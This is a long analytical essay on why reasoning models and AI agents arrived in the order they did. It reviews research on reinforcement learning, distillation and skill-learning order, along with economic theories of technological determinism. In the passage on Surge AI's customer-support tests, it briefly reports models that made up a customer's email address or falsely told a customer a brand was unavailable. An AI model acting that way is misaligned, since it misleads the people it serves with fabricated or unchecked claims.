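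The paper needs to be read with caution because it has a single author, most of its scores come from the labs themselves, and the labs don't all test their models in the same way. Amin found that giving GPT-5.4 more computing power per answer moved its residual by 7.8 points, more than Anthropic's average lean.

That matters for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. Anthropic says extended thinking gives it a notable boost in science, but Amin's table has only one science score for it and doesn't give the mode. If that score is from the mode without extended thinking, much of the model's apparent lean towards coding could come from how Anthropic ran the test. The OpenAI figures have a smaller inconsistency. The science score for o1-preview comes from one attempt at each question, while the score for o1 comes from a vote among 64. With one attempt, o1 scored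 77.3%, so the choice hardly matters here.

DeepSeek's residual fell from +11.2 for V2.5 to −4.7 for V3.2, then rose to +2.3 for V4 Pro. Amin interprets the fall as a lasting change in pretraining, from favouring reasoning to favouring coding.

The data behind DeepSeek's apparent shift from science towards coding look wrong. They show DeepSeek-V3 scoring 75.9 on science and R1 only 71.5, but DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 to reason, which usually raises scores on this kind of test. The V3 figure may come from a different benchmark. If V3 had scored ten points below R1, its residual would be about −6 instead of +8, and DeepSeek would already have been leaning towards coding. The shift shouldn't count as evidence until someone checks the original scores.

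The difference between Anthropic and Google is more believable, partly because Epoch separately found that Claude models differ from other models. But Anthropic's residuals range from −13.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +3.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, a wider spread than the 12-point gap between the two companies' averages. Amin says the residuals describe what changed but can't show why, so a deliberate priority is only one possible cause.

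### Four developers with reasoning models in six months

The main evidence against the priorities explanation is how quickly other labs followed o1. DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic all had reasoning models by late February 2025, less than six months after o1-preview. These companies had different customers, budgets and stated aims. If each had been free to pursue capabilities in its own order, they probably would not all have built reasoning models at nearly the same time.

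One explanation is that the labs were all pursuing the same approach. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls combining language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading labs. They had wanted it for some time, and by 2024 it had become fairly easy to do. Lawfare judged that the o1 breakthrough was probably "relatively simple".

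According to Amodei, so many companies could do this at once because spending on this stage of training was still very low, and raising it from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Any company with a strong pretrained model could afford that. He expected this situation to be temporary.

Imitation is also likely. Amodei says that R1 "essentially replicates" OpenAI's work on o1. OpenAI had published charts showing that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning, so every competitor could see that the approach was worth funding. They couldn't see exactly how to do it, because OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons.

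DeepSeek and Anthropic were both training their models late enough to have imitated o1-preview. Amodei says DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, in November and December 2024, and Willison says Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data runs to October 2024. Both companies must therefore have done at least part of the training after o1-preview was public. Amodei's remark that several companies found the method during 2024 suggests that they had also done some earlier work of their own. Either way, competitive pressure could have sped them up.

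The case for staff movement is much weaker. Amodei and his co-founders had worked at OpenAI, where they were among the first to document how reliably models improve with scale. This may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both believed in spending heavily on training. But Anthropic's founders left before OpenAI's maths team began the work that led to o1, so they can't have taken its method with them. Staff movement wouldn't account for DeepSeek either.

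If four labs arrived at reasoning models independently, that would be strong evidence that something other than their priorities was responsible. If three of them were copying the first, the cluster reflects one decision by OpenAI and three quick responses to it. The sources suggest some of each. Many labs wanted to combine reinforcement learning with language models before o1, and they took o1 as a sign that it was time to spend money on it.

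The labs didn't all train for the same things once they had the method. Anthropic says it gave less weight to competition problems in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is consistent with the model's results on the AIME maths exam. Data Phoenix reports that it scored below o1, o3-mini, R1 and an early version of xAI's Grok 3. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model*, Anthropic also put quick answers and extended thinking into one model, while OpenAI was still selling them separately.

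Claude's weakness in advanced maths didn't last. Around late 2025, Epoch identified advanced maths as an area where Claude models were unusually weak for their general level. About a year later, in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had helped an Anthropic mathematician find. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also credits both Claude and OpenAI's models with candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow certain computations have to be. Anthropic's emphasis on agents and code may have delayed its models' progress in maths, but only by a year or two.

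## Which capabilities had to wait for others?

Companies tried to build agents long before reasoning models existed, and those agents were weak. If the attempts were serious, this is the strongest evidence that some capabilities had to wait for others.

### The first agents

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training AI agents on more than a thousand games, websites and other programs. An agent received the pixels on a screen as input and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped that reinforcement learning on enough of these programs would produce an agent that could handle unfamiliar ones. OpenAI never came close to that goal and later dropped the platform.

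As an invented example, suppose a web task takes ten correct actions in a row, with 50 possible actions at each step. An agent that acts at random succeeds about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, so in practice it never gets a reward to learn from. An agent that already picks the right action half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80%, it succeeds about 11% of the time, which is plenty for reinforcement learning.

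Developers didn't need a successful chatbot to build a narrow agent. In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of its large base model GPT-3 trained to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations. It first learned by imitating people who did the same task, and judges preferred the best version's answers to those people's answers 56% of the time. But WebGPT did only this one task, with a handful of possible actions, and it sometimes relied on untrustworthy websites.

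Adept, a start-up whose founders came from Google and OpenAI, focused entirely on agents. In September 2022 it demonstrated ACT-1, a model that carried out typed requests in a web browser, such as finding a house on a property site or recording a call in sales software. Adept raised more than $400 million but never had a widely used product. In June 2024 Amazon hired its co-founders and some of its staff. Adept said its original plan would have meant devoting a lot of attention to raising money for the base models its agents needed.

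The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT in March 2023. It used an existing model, OpenAI's GPT-4, which was cheaper than training a new one. The program gave GPT-4 a goal, had it write a plan, carried out the steps using web searches and files, and fed the results back to it. AutoGPT attracted a great deal of interest, but users found that it repeated the same steps, lost track of its goal and ran up bills.

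These agents lacked different things. Universe had no pretrained model. AutoGPT used one of the best models then on sale and still failed at long tasks, so a strong base model isn't enough. But Richards couldn't retrain GPT-4, so AutoGPT's failure shows the limits of clever prompting in 2023 and is only weak evidence about what a serious effort to train agents would have achieved. Adept did make such an effort, though with far less money than OpenAI had.

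### Karpathy and Yao on what was missing

Karpathy worked on web agents at OpenAI during the Universe period. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the field had more than once tried to build complete agents too early. An agent that presses keys at random earns rewards so rarely that it learns almost nothing, despite using a great deal of computing power. Karpathy thinks the early agents lacked the knowledge that a network gains from pretraining. He thinks developers can now train agents to use computers because they start from a language model.

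Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a related argument in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He divides reinforcement learning into the learning algorithm, the environment in which the agent acts, and the prior knowledge it starts with. Researchers had long concentrated on the algorithm, and OpenAI bet on the environment with its Universe project. Yao concludes that prior knowledge mattered most, and that it came from language pretraining, which had nothing to do with reinforcement learning.

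Yao goes further than Karpathy and thinks agents also needed reasoning. He once trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to play text adventure games. It took millions of steps to improve at a single game, and the skill didn't carry over to others. A person can handle a new game by thinking about what is probably in a dark room and how to prepare for it. Yao argues that language models needed to reason like this before what they had learned from text could help them much with unfamiliar tasks.

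But the kind of reasoning he has in mind doesn't require a reasoning model. In ReAct, a method that Yao and colleagues published in October 2022, an ordinary language model writes down a thought before it acts. With only one or two examples in the prompt, it beat agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points in simulated household chores and 10 in online shopping. So even if agents need to reason, they might not need the long reinforcement learning runs that produced o1.

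Karpathy and Yao were both explaining, with hindsight, why one approach had won. Experiments can test parts of their argument more directly.

### What reinforcement learning needs from a base model

The same reinforcement learning helps some base models much more than others. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied why in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

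Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two open models of about the same size, started with similarly low scores and received identical training. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

The researchers suspected that the difference came from four habits that help with hard problems:

- checking intermediate results
- abandoning an approach that isn't working
- breaking a problem into smaller goals
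- working backwards from the target.

Qwen already showed these habits before reinforcement learning, and Llama mostly didn't. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, showed them more often but still rarely abandoned a failing approach, so a bigger model doesn't automatically have the right habits.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on sample solutions that showed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or beat Qwen. Samples with wrong answers worked as well as samples with right ones if they showed the habits. When the samples had empty reasoning or filler text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35%, so the benefit didn't come from having more room to write.

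They also changed Llama's pretraining data. They selected maths documents from the web that showed the habits and used another model to rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After more pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text, Llama again did about as well as Qwen. A control set with few of the habits produced little improvement.

The experiment supports the dependency explanation, since reinforcement learning worked well only when the model already had certain habits. But adding the missing habits took little text, equal to about 0.003% of the 300 billion tokens used to pretrain Pythia, an older family of open models. A dependency that takes so little text to meet wouldn't delay a capability for years once developers knew about it.

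Checking and backtracking were the habits that mattered most in Countdown, and Gandhi and colleagues expect different habits to matter most in other tasks. They haven't shown which habits a base model needs before it can learn to run a long software project.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A stricter version of the dependency argument is that reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining has already put in. The best-known evidence for it is the Tsinghua research that Patel raised with Douglas. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded, a measure known as pass@k.

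The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

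Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the chance to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But given 128 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

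Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that it already tended to produce text of that sort. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as researchers then practised it, made models find correct solutions more reliably but didn't give them new ways of reasoning.

One objection is that a base model given enough attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. Another AI model judged the reasoning. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested, up to 1,024.

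They also explain how a reward for correct answers can improve reasoning that the grader never checks. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, are roughly

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

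faulty reasoning: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, correct reasoning gets an advantage of about +1.46 and faulty reasoning about −0.36, so training will favour correct reasoning. But if p is zero, the model produces no correct reasoning for training to favour. The formula explains how a model gets better at something it can already do occasionally, which is close to what Yue and colleagues claimed.

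Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the original result either. When Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand, they found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school maths problems it solved. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass every test by guessing. But they checked only a few dozen problems by hand, while Wen and colleagues used an AI judge to check many more.

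A better reason to doubt the strict version is that the result changes with the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reproduced the pattern on some maths problems, but found that reinforcement learning extended the range of Zebra puzzles models could solve. These logic puzzles are probably rarer in pretraining data than maths and code. Model size mattered too. On the AIME maths exam, the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested.

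### A controlled experiment on all the stages

Nobody outside the labs knows exactly what data most commercial models were pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by making all the training data themselves. They trained small models (100 million parameters) on artificial word problems and set the difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

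The researchers pretrained the base models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of various difficulties. The table shows the results for reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range.

| Test problems | Base model, given 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
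| 2–10 operations | Solves almost all | First attempts improve, but no more problems become solvable |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some | More problems become solvable |
| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | More problems become solvable |

The gain in problems solved within 128 attempts reached 42%, but it largely disappeared when the training problems were too easy or far too hard. This explains much of the earlier disagreement, because studies of familiar maths and code left little room for new abilities to show up. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the debate, similarly concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do but may add new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

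Zhang and colleagues also tested how much pretraining on a subject a base model needs before reinforcement learning can build on it. They kept the arithmetic the same but changed the setting of the problems, as if moving from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When the new setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning couldn't make the skill carry over. When it made up 1%, with only the simplest problems included, the model could go on to learn problems with 20 operations in that setting.

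So the dependency was strict, but again it was easy to satisfy. It also means that developers' priorities matter earlier, when they choose pretraining data. A developer that leaves a kind of task out of that data may be unable to train for it later, however much it spends on reinforcement learning.

The last part of the study tested mid-training, an intermediate stage that continues pretraining on data closer to the tasks used in reinforcement learning. With the same amount of computing power, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. How much mid-training a model needed depended on what the developer wanted from it. Results on the hardest problems improved most when the bulk of the budget went to reinforcement learning, while the best first attempts on moderately hard problems came from spending most of it on mid-training.

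GPT-3 had 1,750 times as many parameters as these models, and arithmetic puzzles are very different from office work. The study is still the clearest evidence here that a capability can be impossible to train without the right foundation and fairly easy to train with it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers retest their models regularly, because tasks that were once too hard become feasible as a model improves. That would produce an order from easy to hard within one domain, but it doesn't imply that a model must finish learning maths before it starts learning web browsing.

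### Learning from a stronger model

Another way to give a small model an ability is distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. A version trained on about 800,000 examples prepared using R1 scored 72.6%.

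Yue and colleagues found a similar difference with a 7-billion-parameter model. The version distilled from R1 solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts, while the version trained with reinforcement learning lost its advantage as the number of attempts grew. Distillation can apparently give a model ways of reasoning that it wouldn't have developed on its own.

The comparison favours distillation in one respect, because it leaves out the resources used to make R1. Somebody first had to train the strong model, starting from a base model good enough to benefit from reinforcement learning. Only the first developer has to do this, because once a strong reasoning model is available, others can copy much of its ability into models that would have struggled to learn it alone. The first developer to reach a capability may therefore need another capability beforehand, but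 not every later developer will.

### A causal order inferred from test scores

The evidence so far concerns stages of training. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to find dependencies between abilities. They used public scores on six benchmarks for more than 1,500 models fine-tuned (trained further) from a few open base models. From these scores, they inferred that general problem-solving affects instruction-following, which affects mathematical reasoning.

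Here is how such a model works, with invented weights. Each ability is a weighted sum of the abilities before it, plus an influence of its own:

instruction-following = 0.5 × general ability + its own influence

maths = 0.4 × general ability + 0.6 × instruction-following + its own influence

Fine-tuning that raises instruction-following by 10 points also raises maths by 6, but raising maths directly by 10 leaves instruction-following unchanged. Raising general ability by 10 adds 5 points to instruction-following and 7 to maths, with some of the maths gain coming through better instruction-following. The researchers infer these abilities from benchmark scores, using the fact that models built on different bases vary in different ways.

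The result depends on strong assumptions: that the effects are linear, that the same causal links connect the abilities in every base model, and that each outside influence acts directly on only one ability. Jin and colleagues allow some departure from the last assumption, but real fine-tuning often breaks it, since one dataset can teach a model both to follow instructions and to do maths. Even if the assumptions hold, the abilities the method identifies may still be partly mixed together, and labels such as "mathematical reasoning" are the researchers' interpretation.

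Of the eight most common base models on the leaderboard, five showed similar patterns of scores. Jin and colleagues set aside the other three and fitted their final causal model to four of the five. That is reasonable for studying a shared structure, but the order they found isn't a finding about language models in general.

Even if the arrows are right, they would show only that better instruction-following improves a model's maths score, perhaps because a maths benchmark requires an answer in a particular format. They wouldn't show that a model must follow instructions well before it can learn maths. None of the six benchmarks tests agents, so the study can't help with the disputed step on OpenAI's ladder. Its most useful, though modest, finding for that ladder is that general problem-solving was the ability most closely related to the computing power used to train the base model.

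### When the data decide the order

Skills can also arrive in a regular order without depending on each other at all. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that models learn many separate skills, starting with the ones they use most often in the training data. In their theory, the kth most common skill is useful for a share of examples

pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

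where α controls how quickly skills become rarer. With α = 0.4, the tenth skill comes up about one twenty-fifth as often as the first. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, it takes about 25 times as long to learn.

One test of the idea used an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. For each subtask, a small network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones added up to an odd or even number. The subtasks were equally complicated and didn't build on each other, but the network learned them roughly in order of frequency, with the most frequent first. Its average loss fell smoothly, although its performance on each subtask improved quite suddenly.

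On this account, whoever chooses the training data determines the order in which a model learns skills. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn any skill. If skill A appears in one document in 10,000 and skill B in one in 100,000, the model learns A after 10 million documents and B after 100 million. If the developer adds enough data to make B 20 times as common, the model learns B after 5 million documents, before A. In either case, an outsider who saw only the finished models might wrongly conclude that the skills had to arrive in that order.

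The experiment can't show that real skills are independent, because the researchers made them independent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the frequency account with a "domino" model that includes dependencies, so each skill is learned after the one before it. If each takes about as long as the last, the tenth skill arrives after 10 units of time instead of 25. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that either an imbalance between tasks or a dependency between them can produce such domino effects, so a sequence alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

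The study of 91 simple tasks by Liu and colleagues is a partial test on real language models. Two of their models, Amber and Crystal, came from the same project but were trained on very different data, one mostly on ordinary language and the other with an emphasis on code. The orders in which they learned the tasks had a rank correlation of 0.87, which is some evidence against the idea that developers can reorder skills at will by changing the data. But both models were trained on a huge amount of text, and almost any mixture may include many examples of very simple skills, such as copying a word.

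Liu and colleagues also built combined tasks out of simpler ones. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, requires changing both the verb form and the capitalization. In 54 of 76 cases the combined task arrived after both components or at the same time as the later one. In 19 it arrived before one component, and in 3 it arrived before both. The researchers tested the models only about once every 20 billion tokens, so they could have missed some exceptions.

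A combined task can arrive before its parts because the model may learn a shortcut for the combination, or because the test of a component is harder than it looks. All three of the clearest exceptions involved naming the first letter of a word, which is awkward for a model that reads text in tokens. Even the tasks that the researchers designed to depend on each other came in the wrong order 29% of the time, so we should be careful about inferring a dependency between capabilities as loosely defined as "reasoning" and "acting as an agent".

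### Did agents need reasoning models?

It is plausible that reasoning had to come before agents, and people in the industry often state this as fact. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ (2025) write that tool use is "downstream from the ability to plan, reason, and operate for long amounts of time". They expect reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to lead to agents that can do remote office work. They give examples of progress but don't test whether agents could have come first.

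The same report describes difficulties that have little to do with reasoning. A task that takes hours slows every round of training, and a single reward at the end gives little guidance about what went right. Websites block automated visitors, and developers have to keep browsers and virtual computers running. Patel and AJ think o3 was clever enough for many tasks but couldn't do them because it lacked the means to gather context and act. If so, agents were delayed partly because they needed engineering work that developers could have started earlier.

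Tests of agents don't show a clear order either. In 2025, Surge AI, a company that builds training environments, gave nine models 150 customer-support tasks at an imaginary computer-parts shop. It sorted their failures into a hierarchy, with basic planning and tool use at the bottom, then adapting to surprises, then keeping to the facts of the situation, and common-sense reasoning at the top. This hierarchy puts one kind of reasoning after most agent skills, whereas OpenAI's ladder puts reasoning before agents.

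One task required finding products by a brand called "VortexLabs". Three models searched for "Vortex Labs", with a space, found nothing and told the customer the shop didn't stock the brand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried other searches until it found the products, but in another task it made up a customer's email address. GPT-5 was better at sticking to the facts, but it didn't infer that a customer who wanted a refund for a parcel that had already arrived was asking to return it.

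The hierarchy is a sensible way to sort errors, but Surge AI based it on the same transcripts whose errors it sorts, and doesn't claim that models must master its levels in order. Surge AI also points out that the simplest errors, such as putting a loyalty tier where a customer number should go, are typical of models that haven't been trained to act as agents. That suggests a lack of relevant training as much as a lack of reasoning.

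Some of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. The word can refer to common sense about a refund, a thought written down before an action, or a long proof, and a developer would train each of them differently. Theories of human development don't settle which capabilities come first in a machine. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) place reasoning on a lower layer than planning and decision-making, partly because planning matures late in people. They acknowledge that their method doesn't validate the dependencies, and note that language models can pass advanced tests while making mistakes in simple counting.

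The labs' record is also mixed on whether agents had to wait for reasoning models. Anthropic released a basic agent before it had a reasoning model, while OpenAI's "Agents" team helped build the company's reasoning model o1.

### A partial order

The evidence supports a partial order, which fixes the sequence of some pairs of capabilities and leaves others open.

| Proposed sequence | Support | Main reason |
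|---|---|---|
| Capable base model, then useful reinforcement learning | Strong | Small experiments show training failing without the right foundation, and Universe failed without one |
| Helpful habits, then large gains in reasoning | Good for small models | Adding the habits closed the gap between Llama and Qwen |
| Simple skills, then combinations of them | Moderate | Most combinations followed their parts, but many didn't |
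| Chatbot, then narrow agent | Weak | OpenAI built WebGPT before ChatGPT |
| Reasoning model, then basic agent | Weak | Anthropic released them in the opposite order |
| Reasoning model, then dependable agent | Unsettled | Reasoning probably helps, but nobody has isolated its effect |

The first link applies to open-ended work with language and computers, where random actions almost never earn a reward. But in games such as Go, reinforcement learning can start from nothing, because an agent can play millions of quick games and somebody always wins.

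Only a direct experiment could settle the last link, whether agents had to wait for reasoning models. Researchers would train two copies of one base model as agents, using the same total computing power for each. One copy would learn to reason about maths and code before training on agent tasks, while the other would train only on agent tasks. If the second copy did as well on long tasks, reasoning models would have been unnecessary for agents. If it did much worse, they would have been a prerequisite, or at least a great help.

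So far, the only well-supported requirement is that a good base model had to come first. Chatbots, reasoning models and basic agents could then have followed in any of six orders. If agents also required a reasoning model, only three of those orders would be possible, but the evidence for that requirement is much weaker.

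## Could developers have chosen otherwise?

Even if developers could have built reasoning models and agents in another order, they may have had little reason to. If any company facing the same costs and rivals would have made the same choices, those choices still caused the order, but an informed observer could have predicted it. Historians and economists had a similar argument about older technologies.

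### The case for a fixed sequence

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that technology develops in one main sequence. He thought a society can't reach the steam mill before the hand mill, or nuclear power before electricity. His evidence was that separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can predict its general direction decades in advance.

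Heilbroner attributed this to what people know and what they can make. Building a steam engine requires some knowledge of how steam behaves, but also large iron cylinders cast with reasonable accuracy, and Watt and Boulton struggled to get the piston to fit. Other industries must be able to supply the parts, which takes specialised firms and a lot of accumulated capital. Heilbroner didn't claim to have proved his case, and admitted that it is easy to mistake sequence for causation.

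His argument works well for pretraining, which had to wait for fast chips, a huge supply of digital text and companies rich enough to pay for both. It is much less convincing for the later rungs of OpenAI's ladder. The age of the hand mill lasted centuries, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each released a reasoning model and a computer-use agent about four months apart, in opposite orders.

Simultaneous invention is also weaker evidence for a fixed order than it looks. Kelly (2010) takes it to suggest that inventions would appear in a very similar sequence if we could rerun history, and the cluster of reasoning models after o1 might seem to be a modern example. But when several teams find the same thing at once, we learn only that it was ready to be found by people who were looking for it. Something else may have been just as ready while hardly anyone was looking for it.

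One of Heilbroner's own footnotes illustrates the problem. He quotes a count of 21 fundamentally different means of flying and at least eight ways to prospect for minerals, and asks why inventions should arrive in such groups if nothing caused them. The cause could be a shared body of knowledge, but it could also be shared demand, since many people wanted to fly.

Mechanize's 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written* applies this kind of determinism to AI. It argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and that bans and barriers "will only delay the inevitable". The essay considers two counterexamples, the worldwide halt to human cloning and the near end of nuclear power in the United States, but argues that we have far less control than they suggest. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since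 it sells training environments and wants to automate the whole economy.

The possibility of delay undermines the claim that the order was inevitable. Suppose reasoning models are due in month 12 and agents in month 18. If something delays only reasoning models by seven months, agents come first, although both still arrive. The order is guaranteed only if delays are shorter than the gaps between technologies, or if they affect neighbouring technologies equally. Mechanize could therefore be right that every technology was inevitable but wrong about their order.

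The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the essay ignores the possibility that people will get better at coordinating. A more coordinated civilisation could choose which of the available technologies to develop, and in what order. This is a good argument about the future, but it is weaker evidence that the past could have gone differently, because the companies that built reasoning models were competing and had no joint plan.

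### How fixing common failures first produces a ladder

Developers' priorities can produce something like a ladder even if nobody plans one and no capability depends on another. Suppose an agent makes unrelated kinds of mistakes, any of which ruins the task. It clicks in the wrong place once every 2 hours of work, misreads a page once every 4, loses a file once every 8, overlooks a new message once every 16 and forgets an instruction once every 32. Each rarer kind of mistake is half as common as the one before, so the agent makes one mistake an hour in total.

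Each new release fixes one kind of mistake, and every fix costs the same. If mistakes happen at random at a rate of R an hour, the chance of finishing a task of t hours is

P = e^(−Rt)

This falls to 50% at a length of t = 0.69 ÷ R. The table shows how that length changes as researchers fix the five kinds of mistake in each of two orders.

| Kinds of mistake fixed | Most common first | Rarest of the five first |
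|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 1 | 1.4 hours | 43 minutes |
| 2 | 2.8 hours | 46 minutes |
| 3 | 5.5 hours | 53 minutes |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 5 | 22 hours | 22 hours |

A sensible team fixes the most common mistake first, and each release doubles the length of the tasks its agent can handle. A team that started by fixing forgotten instructions would add one minute to that length with its first release and would probably lose its funding before the fifth. If both teams completed every fix, they would have the same agent, because no fix required any other. Someone who saw only the successful team's releases might easily conclude that each fix had made the next one possible.

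Any agent has to pass the one-hour mark before the 22-hour mark, so that part of the order is fixed by definition. The researchers' attention explains the steady pace and the order in which the failures disappear. The record of computer use fits this explanation fairly well, since bad clicks were the main problem on the original OSWorld benchmark and forgotten instructions were among the main problems on OSWorld 2.0.

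Progress could speed up in this model if a single fix started to prevent many other mistakes as well, or if developers fixed more kinds of mistake in each release. With two fixes at a time, the task length quadruples with each release. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could speed up progress in this way because it gives developers one procedure for any failure that a program can detect. That would fit Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up with reasoning models, though other explanations fit it too.

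The assumption that every fix takes the same effort is probably wrong. If an agent forgets an instruction only once in 32 hours, it is hard to train it not to, because each practice attempt takes so long. If rare mistakes also take more effort to fix, then ease of development explains part of the order in which capabilities arrived. The mechanism also explains more about agents than about reasoning models, which differ from chatbots in more than the length of task they can handle.

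### What competition rules out

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe explains how free choices can still lead to a predictable result. On a small scale, people argue over a technology and shape it in many ways. Over longer periods and across many rivals, economic and military competition weeds out groups that reject useful technologies. The technologies that survive can then follow a narrow path, even if nobody wanted it.

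Adept, which prioritized agents and lost its founders to Amazon, might be an example of this in AI. But this kind of selection is usually slow. Three other developers soon followed o1-preview with reasoning models, probably prompted by OpenAI's results, without first seeing a rival go out of business.

Developers have more choice when competition leads them to copy each other's successes than when it eliminates those who choose differently, at least if they move first. OpenAI was working on competition maths by 2022, without pressure from a rival's reasoning model. If a developer had instead published equally impressive charts for web agents in early 2024, the others might have copied that work.

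How much competition restricts the order also depends on how much a developer would lose by choosing a different one. In the earlier invented example with partial dependency, building reasoning first brought agents forward by 12 months, an advantage that a rival would almost certainly exploit. If reasoning and agency were independent, building agents first would not delay them, so competition would put little pressure on a developer to start with reasoning. Competition therefore strengthens whatever order dependency and ease already favour, but it has little effect when neither route has much advantage.

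### Chips, profits and a small pool of researchers

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is about research ideas that win because they suit the available computers and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks decades before those networks worked well. The field lacked inexpensive hardware that could do many simple calculations at once until it began using graphics processors, which chip makers had developed largely for video games. Hooker compares a 2012 project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats with work published a year later that did the same job with two such cores and four graphics processors.

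Hooker and Heilbroner both mention Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century but couldn't get them built. Heilbroner thinks Babbage's machine came too soon, which supports the idea of a fixed sequence, while Hooker sees a good idea that lost because the hardware wasn't there. These views are compatible, because a technology can strictly depend on hardware whose timing was accidental. Large neural networks depended on chips that do many calculations at once, but when those chips became cheap had a lot to do with demand for better video games.

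Hooker's argument helps explain why every major developer started with large neural networks trained on text. It is less useful for explaining the order in which reasoning models and agents arrived, because by then developers were using similar chips for both.

Economists have better evidence that profit can change the direction of research. Because sales can be a result of progress, Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), used changes in the age of the American population, which affect the market for a drug for reasons unrelated to research. More new drugs appeared in the categories whose markets grew.

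*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al., 2016) found something similar in the car industry. Car makers that faced higher fuel prices patented more clean technology. But they also tended to keep working on whatever they had worked on before, so an early choice could last. AI coding may have benefited from both effects. Nobody has yet found an AI equivalent of the baby boom, an outside event that suddenly made one capability more valuable without also making it easier to build.

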